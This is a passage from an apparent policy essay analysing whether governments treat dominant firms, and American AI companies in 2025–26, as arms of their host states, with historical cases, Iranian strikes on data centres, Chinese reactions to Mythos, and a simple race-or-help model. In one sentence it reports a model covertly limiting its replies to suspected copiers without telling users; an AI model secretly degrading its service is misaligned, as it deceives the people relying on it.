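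By March 2026 Norway had stopped answering, and the United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board recorded that three years had passed "without any progress". It concluded that Norway was breaking its obligations but that the Board had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies, and it referred the matter to a world conference in 2027.

Because only governments take part in the ITU's procedure, Iran's choice of target is weak evidence of how it viewed Starlink. Its demand that Norway and the United States make the operator disable the terminals is better evidence, because it implies that Iran thought both could stop the company and were choosing not to. That was probably true of the United States. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the United States had loosened its sanctions so that technology companies could offer Iranians more internet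 services, and Musk had responded publicly that he was activating Starlink. The company and its host agreed on Iran, whereas they had sometimes differed over Ukraine. A government that used the refusals over Ukraine to predict how Starlink would behave in Iran would therefore have been badly wrong.

### Did Washington move Israel to restrain NSO?

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, software that takes over a phone and hands its data, microphone and camera to a government client. On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List. Later that month an Israeli newspaper revealed that Israel had cut the list of countries approved for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. Much of this account holds up, but the evidence that the US listing caused the cut is shaky. If it did, the case would be the best example on record of a foreign government treating a firm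 as separate from its host state and getting the host to restrain it.

The US government presented NSO as separate from Israel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) bases the listing on the company's own conduct in supplying spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. The State Department added that it was not acting against the countries where the companies were based, according to The Hill's *Commerce Department blacklists four groups linked to cyber surveillance operations*.

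Israel had considerable control over NSO. The company needed a licence from the defence ministry to export Pegasus, so the state could block any foreign sale. There is also evidence that the state used its influence to promote sales. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and the Israeli government encouraged it to keep working with Saudi Arabia. The report relies on unnamed officials and company insiders.

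Middle East Eye's *Pegasus* relays a further New York Times account of what happened when the Saudi licence later ran out. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who told the defence ministry to fix the problem. An official asked NSO to switch the Saudi system back on. An NSO compliance officer refused without a signed authorisation, then accepted an email once the official explained that the order came from Netanyahu. The ministry delivered the permit a day later.

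That is close to a power to direct, although it's an easy test because the state was asking the company to serve a paying customer. Robinson, who covers the Middle East for CFR, notes reports that Israel offered Pegasus to other governments as a diplomatic incentive, which Israeli officials deny. Lawfare mentions NSO's purported ties to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. A hostile government could easily have concluded from this evidence that Pegasus was an instrument of Israeli foreign policy.

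Washington distinguished between NSO and the Israeli state, but some Israeli officials seem not to have accepted the distinction. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, cites reports that Washington told Israel's defence ministry less than an hour before announcing the listing, and that officials there were "furious". Reactionary International, a campaign site, quotes Yigal Unna, a former head of Israel's cyber directorate, as saying that NSO's critics were "aiming at the blue and white flag hanging behind it".

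The timing is the biggest problem for the popular account that the American listing caused Israel to shorten its cyber export list. Orbach (2021) broke the story of the shorter list in *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, and wrote that the ministry had updated it at the beginning of November, within days of the American announcement. If Israeli officials had under an hour's notice, the listing can hardly have caused a change that they had probably been preparing for weeks. Orbach says it is unclear whether they saw the listing coming. The ministry told him only that it constantly reassesses its policy.

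Israel had also faced growing pressure since July 2021, when a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. According to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer*, Israel's review of its export policy dates from those reports, more than three months before the listing. French president Emmanuel Macron's number had appeared among the possible targets. The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* reports that the new list came a week after a secret meeting between French and Israeli officials about him.

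American influence is easier to see in what Israel did next. In early December 2021, the White House called NSO's software a serious counterintelligence risk, after news that someone had used it to hack the phones of American diplomats in Uganda. Days later, Israel's defense ministry tightened the declaration that every foreign buyer must sign (Kogosowski, 2021, *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*). President Biden's Summit for Democracy, which had surveillance technology on its agenda, began that same week.

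The cut was also smaller than it sounds. Israeli companies could still sell to countries outside the 37 with a special licence, as The Record later explained in a correction to its story. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco lost their place on the approved list, but sales to them were not banned. By Orbach's figures, offensive tools brought in perhaps 10% of the industry's $10 billion in annual revenue, so Israel was risking part of a business worth about $1 billion a year. It could bear that loss to keep on good terms with Washington and Paris.

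The listing hurt NSO itself much more. Its incoming chief executive resigned, and the company came close to defaulting on its debts. Two American funds considering buying it discussed shutting down Pegasus. WhatsApp was also suing NSO in California for hacking its users. Like Britain in 1952, NSO tried in court to blur the line between a company and a government. Its lawyers argued that it deserved a state's immunity because its customers were states. Five days after the listing, a federal appeals court rejected this argument and held that a private company can never claim such immunity.

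How long Washington will keep up the pressure is uncertain. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported in May that the Trump administration would not seek to remove NSO from the blacklist. In November, David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became NSO's president and promised in an interview to get it removed (Kahana, 2025). He had apparently not succeeded by mid-2026, since Miller & Chevalier, a Washington law firm, counted no removals of any company in the first half of that year. Israel has also been loosening its defence export rules. Its defence ministry announced simpler licensing and a longer list of countries exempt from one stage of it (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025), but it is unclear whether spyware will benefit.

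In the NSO case, the United States distinguished the firm from its host, Israel, and punished only the firm. Israel did tighten its rules, but it had been helping NSO to sell, and it acted because the company had become a diplomatic embarrassment, not because it shared American worries about the firm. A host that feared its own dominant firm might be a more willing partner for foreign governments than Israel was for Washington.

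### Alliance, control and the limits of five cases

| Case | Host's real control | Foreign government's relation to host | Apparent reading | Acted against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1695 | Loose; none over the pirate | Distant, recently at war with the Company | All the English as one | The Company | The Company paid and pushed London to hunt the pirates |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1951–53 | 51% ownership, but ministers struggled to move the chairman | Hostile | Extension | The company's property, then Britain | The company lost its monopoly; conflict between states and a coup |
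| Huawei, from 2012 | Disputed; strong power to stop, unproven power to direct | Rival | Extension | Mainly the company | Huawei lost business and moved closer to Beijing; China detained two Canadians |
| Starlink, from 2021 | Strong power to stop; the company made key choices in Ukraine | Rivals (Russia, China, Iran) | Mostly extension; Russia also approached Musk | Host states, through threats and complaints | No visible restraint |
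| NSO, 2021 | Licence for every export, and some power to direct | Ally | Separate actor | The company | NSO nearly defaulted; Israel tightened its rules, partly for other reasons |

Actual control is a poor predictor of how foreign governments assigned responsibility. The Mughal authorities blamed the East India Company for a man whom neither it nor the Crown controlled. The United States publicly treated NSO as separate from the Israeli state, even though Israel licensed NSO's sales and had asked it to restore a client's service. How friendly the foreign government was with the host state fits these cases better, and it also fits Australia's handling of OpenAI.

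The Commerce Department's November 2021 announcement listed both NSO and Positive Technologies, a Russian company accused of trafficking in hacking tools. The US Treasury had already sanctioned Positive Technologies that April for supporting Russian government clients, including the FSB security service. NSO had government clients too, and purported ties to an intelligence unit, but Washington did not sanction it as an arm of Israel.

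At least two explanations for this do not assume that alliance changes what governments believe. American officials may have privately thought that NSO served Israeli policy without minding much, because they did not expect Israel to use the firm against them. In that case, alliance affects how much governments fear the host, and their public statements about the firm are only diplomatic courtesy. Allies also tend to know more about each other's politics, so their judgments may be better informed. Britain's long inspection of Huawei suggests that close knowledge matters, because Britain was not China's ally and yet, for a time, saw less Chinese state influence in the company's products than Washington did.

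Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since only one involves an ally. They are also famous cases, and a quarrel usually becomes famous because it went badly. Governments must have dealt quietly with many other foreign companies that offended them, and they probably treated those companies as separate actors more often than this table suggests. It seems safe to say only that an analyst who knows how a foreign government regards the host state can make a better first guess than one who knows only the firm's contracts and shareholders.

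None of these firms had outgrown its host. The East India Company came nearest about a century after Every's raid, when its army was larger than Britain's. But by then Parliament had put a government board over it, and in 1858 the Crown took over its rule in India. All the firms in the table also needed something that a government could withhold, such as a port, an oilfield, a supply of chips or an export licence. A foreign government that correctly saw a dominant AI firm as a separate actor might have nothing to withhold that the firm needed. It would then have to rely on the host, which might have lost control of the firm.

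## How governments treated American AI firms in 2025 and 2026

The older cases suggest that a government's treatment of a foreign company depends more on its relations with the host state than on how much the host actually controls the company. But those cases are hard to compare because they involve companies as different as a chartered trading company and a spyware maker. The events of 2025 and 2026 allow a fairer comparison because Iran, China and America's allies dealt with the same few American companies, under the same president and mostly in the same months. Any differences in how they treated those companies are probably due to differences between the governments.

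Official acts are the best evidence of how a government sees a company, because a government gives something up when it fires a missile, bans exports or signs a contract. A spokesman's statement requires little sacrifice and is often meant for several audiences. Reports from anonymous officials may be accurate, but the officials had some reason for talking.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (China Daily, 2026). On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and another drone came down near an Amazon site in Bahrain. CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East* quotes the company's account of structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment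 services and delivery apps in the region had outages.

According to Fortune (2026), Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers chose the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. The US military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence functions that use Claude. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes disrupted any of that work.

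Two days before Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Iran did not mention the order among the reasons it gave in the press, and it had little apparent reason to care, since American forces were still using the model in operations against it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also couldn't have protected the data centers, because they belong to Amazon, which has its own military customers. An AI company that rents computing power is exposed to attacks on the company that owns it.

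The list of targets soon grew. On 10 March Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, named offices and infrastructure in the Gulf and Israel belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and others. The next day a military spokesman said Iran was now free to attack American and Israeli banks and "economic centres" in the region because Israel had hit a bank branch in Tehran (The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). The same day, the American medical technology company Stryker reported a cyberattack, which a hacker group called Handala claimed. The security company Palo Alto Networks connects Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry, while Chris Krebs, a former head of America's cyber defence agency, calls its ties to Iran "blurry".

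At the end of March the Guards set American technology companies a deadline of 8 p.m. on 1 April and urged employees and people living nearby to leave (Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026)). Missiles then struck a Bahraini telecoms site that houses Amazon equipment, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026)). A day later the Guards said they had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai's government denied. The Guards said publicly that they were disabling a "terror machine" in response to the killing of Iranians (IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*), which gave the strikes both a military purpose and a motive of revenge.

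In July the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, although Tasnim had already reported in April that the Amazon site there was destroyed. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on Amazon's service page, while The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) points to more support for the claim. Iran again gave more than one reason. The Guards called the attack retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin, while The New York Sun reports that Iran cited Amazon's support for the US military's use of AI. The Jerusalem Post quotes the Guards describing a campaign to clear the region of radars and air defences, though they may have meant the American bases in Jordan that they also claimed to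 have hit.

Amazon said in September that the damage had left it unable to restore data that customers had kept only in the affected region.

By the autumn Iran was threatening to attack American targets if the fighting resumed. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, lists American data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables as at risk. Around the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region and that AI data centres could be among them. He predicted an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) rejects the prediction, noting that the losses would fall mainly on the Gulf economies.

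In March, Iran mostly described these companies as military suppliers. That fits Amazon and Palantir well but not the banks, and Rezaei's threat has nothing to do with who hosts the Pentagon's software. Iran's emphasis seems to have shifted from the companies' usefulness to the American military towards their value to the American economy. Practical reasons probably mattered too, since data centres in the Gulf are large, fragile and, unlike those in Virginia, within range of Iranian drones.

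The military argument for attacking Amazon, that it helps American intelligence, assumes that Amazon's power serves the American state. A government trying to hurt the American economy could attack Amazon even if it believed that the company's managers detested the president. Iran's strikes are therefore weaker evidence of its beliefs about the companies than they seem. They do show that a government at war with the host nation will attack the host's companies whichever it believes, starting with the sites it can reach, even those in a third country.

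### China's fear of Mythos

China and the United States are rivals at peace, and China has not attacked any American data centres. Its officials have still commented often on American AI companies, and they were suspicious of them before Mythos. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. American officials had used the same argument against Huawei. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

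Anthropic gave Beijing more specific grounds for concern. In 2025 it barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing American national security. That November it accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. On 7 April 2026 it announced an early version of Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find flaws in software. It gave access to selected partners, none of them Chinese.

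Shortly afterwards, at an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's staff for access to the model, and they refused. The New York Times reported the exchange, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model* and Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

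If the officials were right that the think tank employee was speaking for the Chinese state, the request is the best sign that Beijing thought Anthropic could decide for itself, since there is little point in asking a company for something that only its government can grant. But Beijing had nothing to lose by asking, and may have done so to find out who would answer. The officials may also have been wrong. They were making an extension reading of their own when they assumed that the employee's request came from the state.

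In August, Bloomberg published a fuller account of Chinese officials' thinking, which NDTV Profit reprinted as *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. People familiar with the matter said that the officials feared models like Mythos as offensive weapons, and also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. The officials saw Mythos both as a weapon that Washington might use and as a product that a company was refusing to sell them.

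According to the same people, Beijing was planning no immediate action against Anthropic but was preparing responses, such as sanctions or a place on a restricted-entity list, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. American AI companies would then be punished for something their government had done. Beijing had already used this method in June, when it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that support the Chinese military.

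A government can punish a company to put pressure on its host nation without believing that the host runs the company, so these plans do not prove the extension reading, even though they seem to fit it. China's restraint towards Anthropic likewise does not show that it sees the company as independent. Anthropic does no business in China, so sanctions would barely hurt it, and Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September.

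Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai quoted by Bloomberg, was more specific, saying that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. His claim concerns what Washington could obtain from the companies, whatever their managers prefer, and American law gives it some support.

Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that the National Security Agency, which conducts much American electronic espionage, was already testing Mythos, Anthropic's best model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months earlier. A Chinese analyst who followed only the lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have underestimated the danger that Anthropic's models posed to China.

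### What Chen Yixin and the foreign ministry said

On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published an essay on the dangers of AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now find software flaws in large numbers and carry out complex attacks on their own, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

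The phrase could cover almost anyone, since "organizations" may mean AI companies, criminal gangs or foreign intelligence agencies, and Chen did not need to specify which. The rest of the essay focuses more on states. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), he opens by calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He also warned that countries with a lead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise standards, as The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports. The published accounts of the essay do not mention a company losing control of its own systems or defying its own government.

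Chen's job may explain that. A spy chief looks for foreign enemies, and his first concern was the use of AI to spread political rumours and threaten Communist Party rule. The Cyberspace Administration has a different job. One day after the essay, it released a new version of its guidance on AI governance, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. A system that escapes its makers' control also endangers the host state, so officials who worry about this have something to discuss with Washington. As with Google and AlphaGo, different offices of the same government had different concerns.

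On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that China's foreign ministry had to deal with. He called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI and wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and urged Washington to keep the best chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

Two days later Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On the same Monday President Trump described efforts to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

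Beijing had very clear evidence that Anthropic and the president disagreed, but their disagreement was about the speed of American AI. Amodei and the White House largely agreed on keeping the United States ahead of China, and Amodei was often more insistent about it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describing the problem from Beijing's side, asked what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wanted it while restricting China's computing power.

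China's foreign ministry treated Amodei's views as his own, which fits the separate-actor reading, while the Global Times treated them as American containment. Neither response made Beijing more willing to help. The hopeful argument about separate actors assumes that a foreign government that sees the firm as independent will also see the host as a possible partner against it. But an independent company can be more hostile to that government than the host is. The foreign government may then want the host to restrain the company, but it won't want the host to control the company's systems.

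Chinese opinion was more relaxed outside government. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI", but that Chinese programmers like it and some technology outlets were sympathetic to Anthropic after its fight with the Pentagon. The public dispute did affect how these observers saw the company, but they were journalists and programmers, and nothing suggests that they advise the military.

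### The same argument in reverse

Washington treats Chinese AI companies in much the same way. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale by copying models through distillation (Fox Business, *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*). In July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system said to rival some of the best American ones. In September three American security agencies issued an advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

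Chinese ministries answered each threat or accusation against the companies. On 27 July the commerce ministry called the sanctions threats a typical form of "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Asked about the September accusations, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she had not read the specific reports, but she credited China's progress in AI to national self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). The commerce ministry dismissed those accusations as groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

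China's defense of the companies doesn't prove that they belong to the state, though an American official might take it that way. A government may defend a company that it can't direct, as Britain did with Anglo-Iranian Oil. The Chinese statements also fall well short of legally adopting the companies' conduct as China's own, because the ministries denied that anyone had done wrong. They do indicate that the Chinese government will oppose the United States if it sanctions Moonshot.

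Anthropic's complaints about Chinese copying closely matched the White House's. The company had warned that foreign laboratories could feed copied abilities into military and surveillance systems, and the April memo raised similar concerns while the government was defending its ban on the company in court. Amodei visited the White House that same month, and officials called the talks productive. From Beijing's perspective, the American government was protecting the property of a company it had just blacklisted. A Chinese official could conclude that the two were still on the same side, which was largely true where China was concerned.

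In its July statement, China's commerce ministry distinguished American companies from the American state. It pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models and that some large American companies had defended distillation, and it urged Washington to listen to them. The ministry would have gained nothing by citing these companies against Washington if it saw them as mere extensions of the government. Beijing seems to make this distinction readily when it wants customers or allies among American companies, but less readily for the few that build the most powerful systems.

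### Allies and the June shutdown

America's allies saw the June directive, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days, as a threat to themselves rather than as welcome proof that a host state could restrain a powerful company within hours. At the Group of Seven summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, describes the warning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

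Ferren also describes a problem that the company alone caused. On 11 June, a day before the directive, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its replies to users suspected of trying to copy it. An ally that depends on such a model can therefore lose full use of it if the company weakens it without telling anyone or if Washington orders the company to withdraw it. The allied complaints reported in the press were about Washington.

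Canada took the danger of the models seriously. It belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, whose leaders warned on 22 June that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the warning while Fable and Mythos were still unavailable. A government that expects AI-assisted attacks will want the best AI for its own defence, so it will also resent an ally that withholds it.

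This counts against the idea that foreign governments will help a host nation restrain its firm as soon as they see the two as separate. They may object if the restraint falls on them. Washington's order restricted access by nationality, so by its terms it shut out Canadians but not Americans. Foreign governments might have been more receptive to a limit on what the company could build or release anywhere. Australia and more than 20 other countries called for that kind of control in September.

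The shutdown strengthened calls for home-grown AI, but a national model alone would not end a country's dependence on American companies. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a Canadian estimate that three American companies control 85% of Canada's cloud computing. The article expects many national AI projects to be built on Chinese code. Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, so a government can run those models on its own machines and no supplier can switch them off. The government would still depend on China for the next version and on whoever supplies its chips.

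The Prospect article is commentary, and an allied minister's praise for sovereign AI does not mean the government has paid for any. Such plans are also weak evidence of how a government sees Anthropic. Canada could fear being cut off and want a replacement whether it saw the company as entirely independent or as an extension of American power, because Washington's power to stop the company hurt Canadian users.

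Allied law and testing arrangements are better evidence. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its duties on the company that offers a model, wherever that company is based. Providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the European Commission can demand information from them and fine them. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code on how to comply, while OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign, which suggests that no single government was setting the American companies' policy.

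Britain also deals directly with American AI companies, as Australia did when it took the Medicare breach to OpenAI, and treats them as organisations that can make and keep promises. In 2025 it signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its government-run AI Security Institute tests new American models with the companies' cooperation, sometimes before release. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, British institutions were among the roughly 40 that had access, according to The European Conservative.

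Washington sometimes intervenes in these dealings. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A European regulator may treat a company as separate from its government when fining it, but the American government may then respond on its behalf, much as Beijing does for Moonshot.

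### Contracts with companies instead of treaties with Washington

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers should build on these direct dealings. In an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, a week into the shutdown, he advised them to sign contracts with American AI companies rather than technology treaties with Washington. He argued that a treaty is vulnerable to every other dispute between the two governments. Under his plan, a country would build data centres quickly and offer the computing power to American companies. In return, it would demand that any model sold in the United States also be sold in that country.

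The companies would then have money and machines at stake in the country, so if Washington tried to cut the country off again, they would lobby for an exemption. The plan relies on a version of the separate-actor reading in which the company's interests differ from the government's and the company is strong enough at home to defend them.

The June shutdown gives that version little support. Anthropic obeyed at once, although it risked losing customers all over the world. Leicht could reply that no government had yet signed the sort of contract he recommends, so nobody knows how hard a company would fight to keep such a contract.

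Iran's strikes suggest that a middle power that gains a company's loyalty by hosting its data centres may also become a target for the enemies of the company's home country. The Gulf states had gone further than most in hosting American computing, and Iran has threatened the ten-square-mile campus that OpenAI is building in the United Arab Emirates. Countries within range of a hostile neighbour's drones can't ignore this risk, though Canada probably can.

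Each of these contracts would also give the company another country to run its systems in and another government with a reason to speak up for it. A host that wanted to shut down a dangerous system would have to deal with data centres on foreign soil and allies who had paid for access. If a firm were close to dominance, Leicht's plan could weaken the host's power to stop it when other countries most needed the host to be able to do so.

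Leicht thinks contracts may not be enough. If access to the best models matters as much as he suspects, and Washington stays as unpredictable as it was in June, he sees no secure alternative to building a rival. He estimates that this would cost a group that might include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The group would need some three million advanced chips, which Washington could refuse to let it buy, and probably American coding tools to get started. To obtain them, its members might have to threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and memory that American companies need.

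He thinks this probably won't happen, because treasuries would have to borrow for a project with no clear customers. It would be balancing in the full sense, with its members concerned mainly about an ally's control of supply and less about the companies.

### Separating acts from words

The table sorts the main observations by the kind of evidence behind them. "Both" means a government could have behaved this way on either reading.

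| Observation | Kind of evidence | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Iran strikes Amazon's Gulf data centres | Official act | Both; a wartime enemy gains from the damage either way |
| Iran says the centres serve American forces | Statement | Extension |
| Rezaei threatens data centres as economic targets | Statement | Both |
| China restricts exports to two American rare-earth companies | Official act | Both; it punishes companies for Washington's decision |
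| A Chinese think tank asks Anthropic for Mythos | Anonymous report | Separate actor, weakly |
| China plans sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acts | Anonymous report | Both, leaning to extension |
| Chen's essay on Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Statement | Both, leaning to extension |
| The foreign ministry answers Amodei | Statement | Separate actor, though a hostile one |
| Carney warns against relying on American models | Reported private remark | Both |
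| EU law and British testing address the companies directly | Official acts | Separate actor |

The clear evidence that governments treat AI firms as separate from their host state comes from US allies. This matches the older cases, but allies also have easier ways to deal with a company directly. Britain can ask Anthropic for a model and expect to get it, while China asked and did not get one. A government that the companies refuse to serve can deal only with their host government, so it will appear to treat the firms as extensions of that state whether or not it sees them that way.

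None of the official acts by Iran or China shows whether either government believes the companies are independent of Washington, because each act made sense either way. A clearer test would be a case in which a company and Washington wanted different things from the hostile government. Amodei's essay gave Beijing a small opening of that kind, because it showed a chief executive asking for a slowdown that the US president rejected. Beijing attacked the parts about China and, at least in public, did not try to use the disagreement.

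## Working out whether a government will race or help

Two governments can agree on whether an AI firm's power is its host state's power and still treat the firm differently, because one of them would lose much more by being wrong. This is one reason why what Iran and China did in 2026 fits either reading. A small model helps separate what a government believes from what it stands to lose. In the model, a host state has a dominant firm, and a rival government must either help the host restrain the firm or race to build up its own AI. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them, so only results that hold when the numbers change are worth keeping.

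### The rival's choice

Let *q* be the probability, in the rival's view, that the host will end up able to use the firm's power against it. The rival could help the host by sharing intelligence about the firm, refusing to sell the firm chips, or holding back its own AI programme while the host acts. The table gives the rival's losses.

| | Firm is separate | Firm is an arm of the host |
|---|---|---|
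| Rival helps | −1 | −10 |
| Rival races | −5 | −6 |

Every entry is negative because a dominant foreign firm is bad for the rival whatever the rival does. If the firm is separate from its host, the rival loses little by helping and ends up facing a restrained firm, while racing wastes money and restrains nobody. If the firm is an arm of the host, a rival that helps holds itself back while the host gains the firm's power, whereas a rival that races is still behind but has something to defend itself with.

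The expected value of helping is −1(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or −1 − 9*q*. The expected value of racing is −5(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or −5 − *q*. Helping is better only when *q* is below 0.5. At *q* = 0.3, helping gives −3.7 and racing gives −5.3, so the rival helps. At *q* = 0.7, helping gives −7.3 and racing gives −5.7, so the rival races.

If the −10 becomes −20, perhaps because the rival thinks the host would use the firm to disarm it, the value of helping becomes −1 − 19*q*. Helping is then better only when 4 > 18*q*, which means *q* must be below about 0.22. The rival with *q* = 0.3 switches from helping to racing without having changed its mind about the firm.

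As in the earlier calculation about preparing against a firm that is probably independent, the threshold depends only on the relative size of the two possible mistakes. Racing when the firm is separate from the host leaves the rival 4 worse off than helping would have. Helping when the firm is an arm of the host leaves it 4 worse off than racing would have, or 14 worse off once the −10 becomes −20. The threshold is therefore 4/8 with the −10 and 4/18 with the −20. An analyst who can't put numbers on a government's fears can still ask how many times worse the government would find one mistake than the other.

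An ally has less to fear from the host, so its −10 might be −5. Helping is then worth −1 − 4*q*, which is better than racing even at *q* = 1. Australia could be certain that OpenAI's power was American power and still prefer to help Washington restrain the company. That would explain why, in the older cases, friendship with the host predicted a government's behaviour better than the host's actual control did. It also means an ally's help is poor evidence of whether it sees the firm's power as the host's.

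Racing does less to protect a rival that is too far behind to catch up. If the −6 becomes −9 for such a rival, helping is better whenever *q* is below 0.8. Most governments are probably in this position with AI, since they lack the chips to race. But a government that finds racing useless may look for a third option, such as sabotage.

### The chance of a later takeover

A firm can become an arm of its host after the rival has chosen whether to race or help. Let *a* be the chance that the firm is already an arm, and *z* the chance that the host later takes over a firm that is not. The chance that the firm is or becomes an arm is then *q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*z*. If *a* is 0.2 and *z* is 0.4, *q* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is just over the threshold. A rival that is 80% sure the firm is independent today therefore still races.

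Foreign planners have reasons to put *z* well above zero. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects governments to become more involved in AI as it gains military and economic importance, and finds no credible account of how today's light regulation could last. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commission can't order such a program, but its report shows Chinese planners that some people in Washington want one.

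With these numbers, a host gains more by changing what the rival expects to happen than by proving that the firm is independent today. Complete proof of independence would bring *a* to zero and *q* down to 0.4, while halving *z* to 0.2 and leaving *a* alone would bring *q* down to 0.36. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon is evidence about *a*. It is weak evidence of what Washington would do with a firm it could not do without, and it may even suggest that officials would seize such a firm sooner. Reassurance can be partial, since in the example *q* has to fall only from 0.52 to just under 0.5. Patell and Guest make a similar point about preventive war, that it may be enough to keep a rival below the threshold for acting. A more frightened rival, with a threshold of 0.22 and the same *a*, would need to believe that the chance of a takeover was under 3%.

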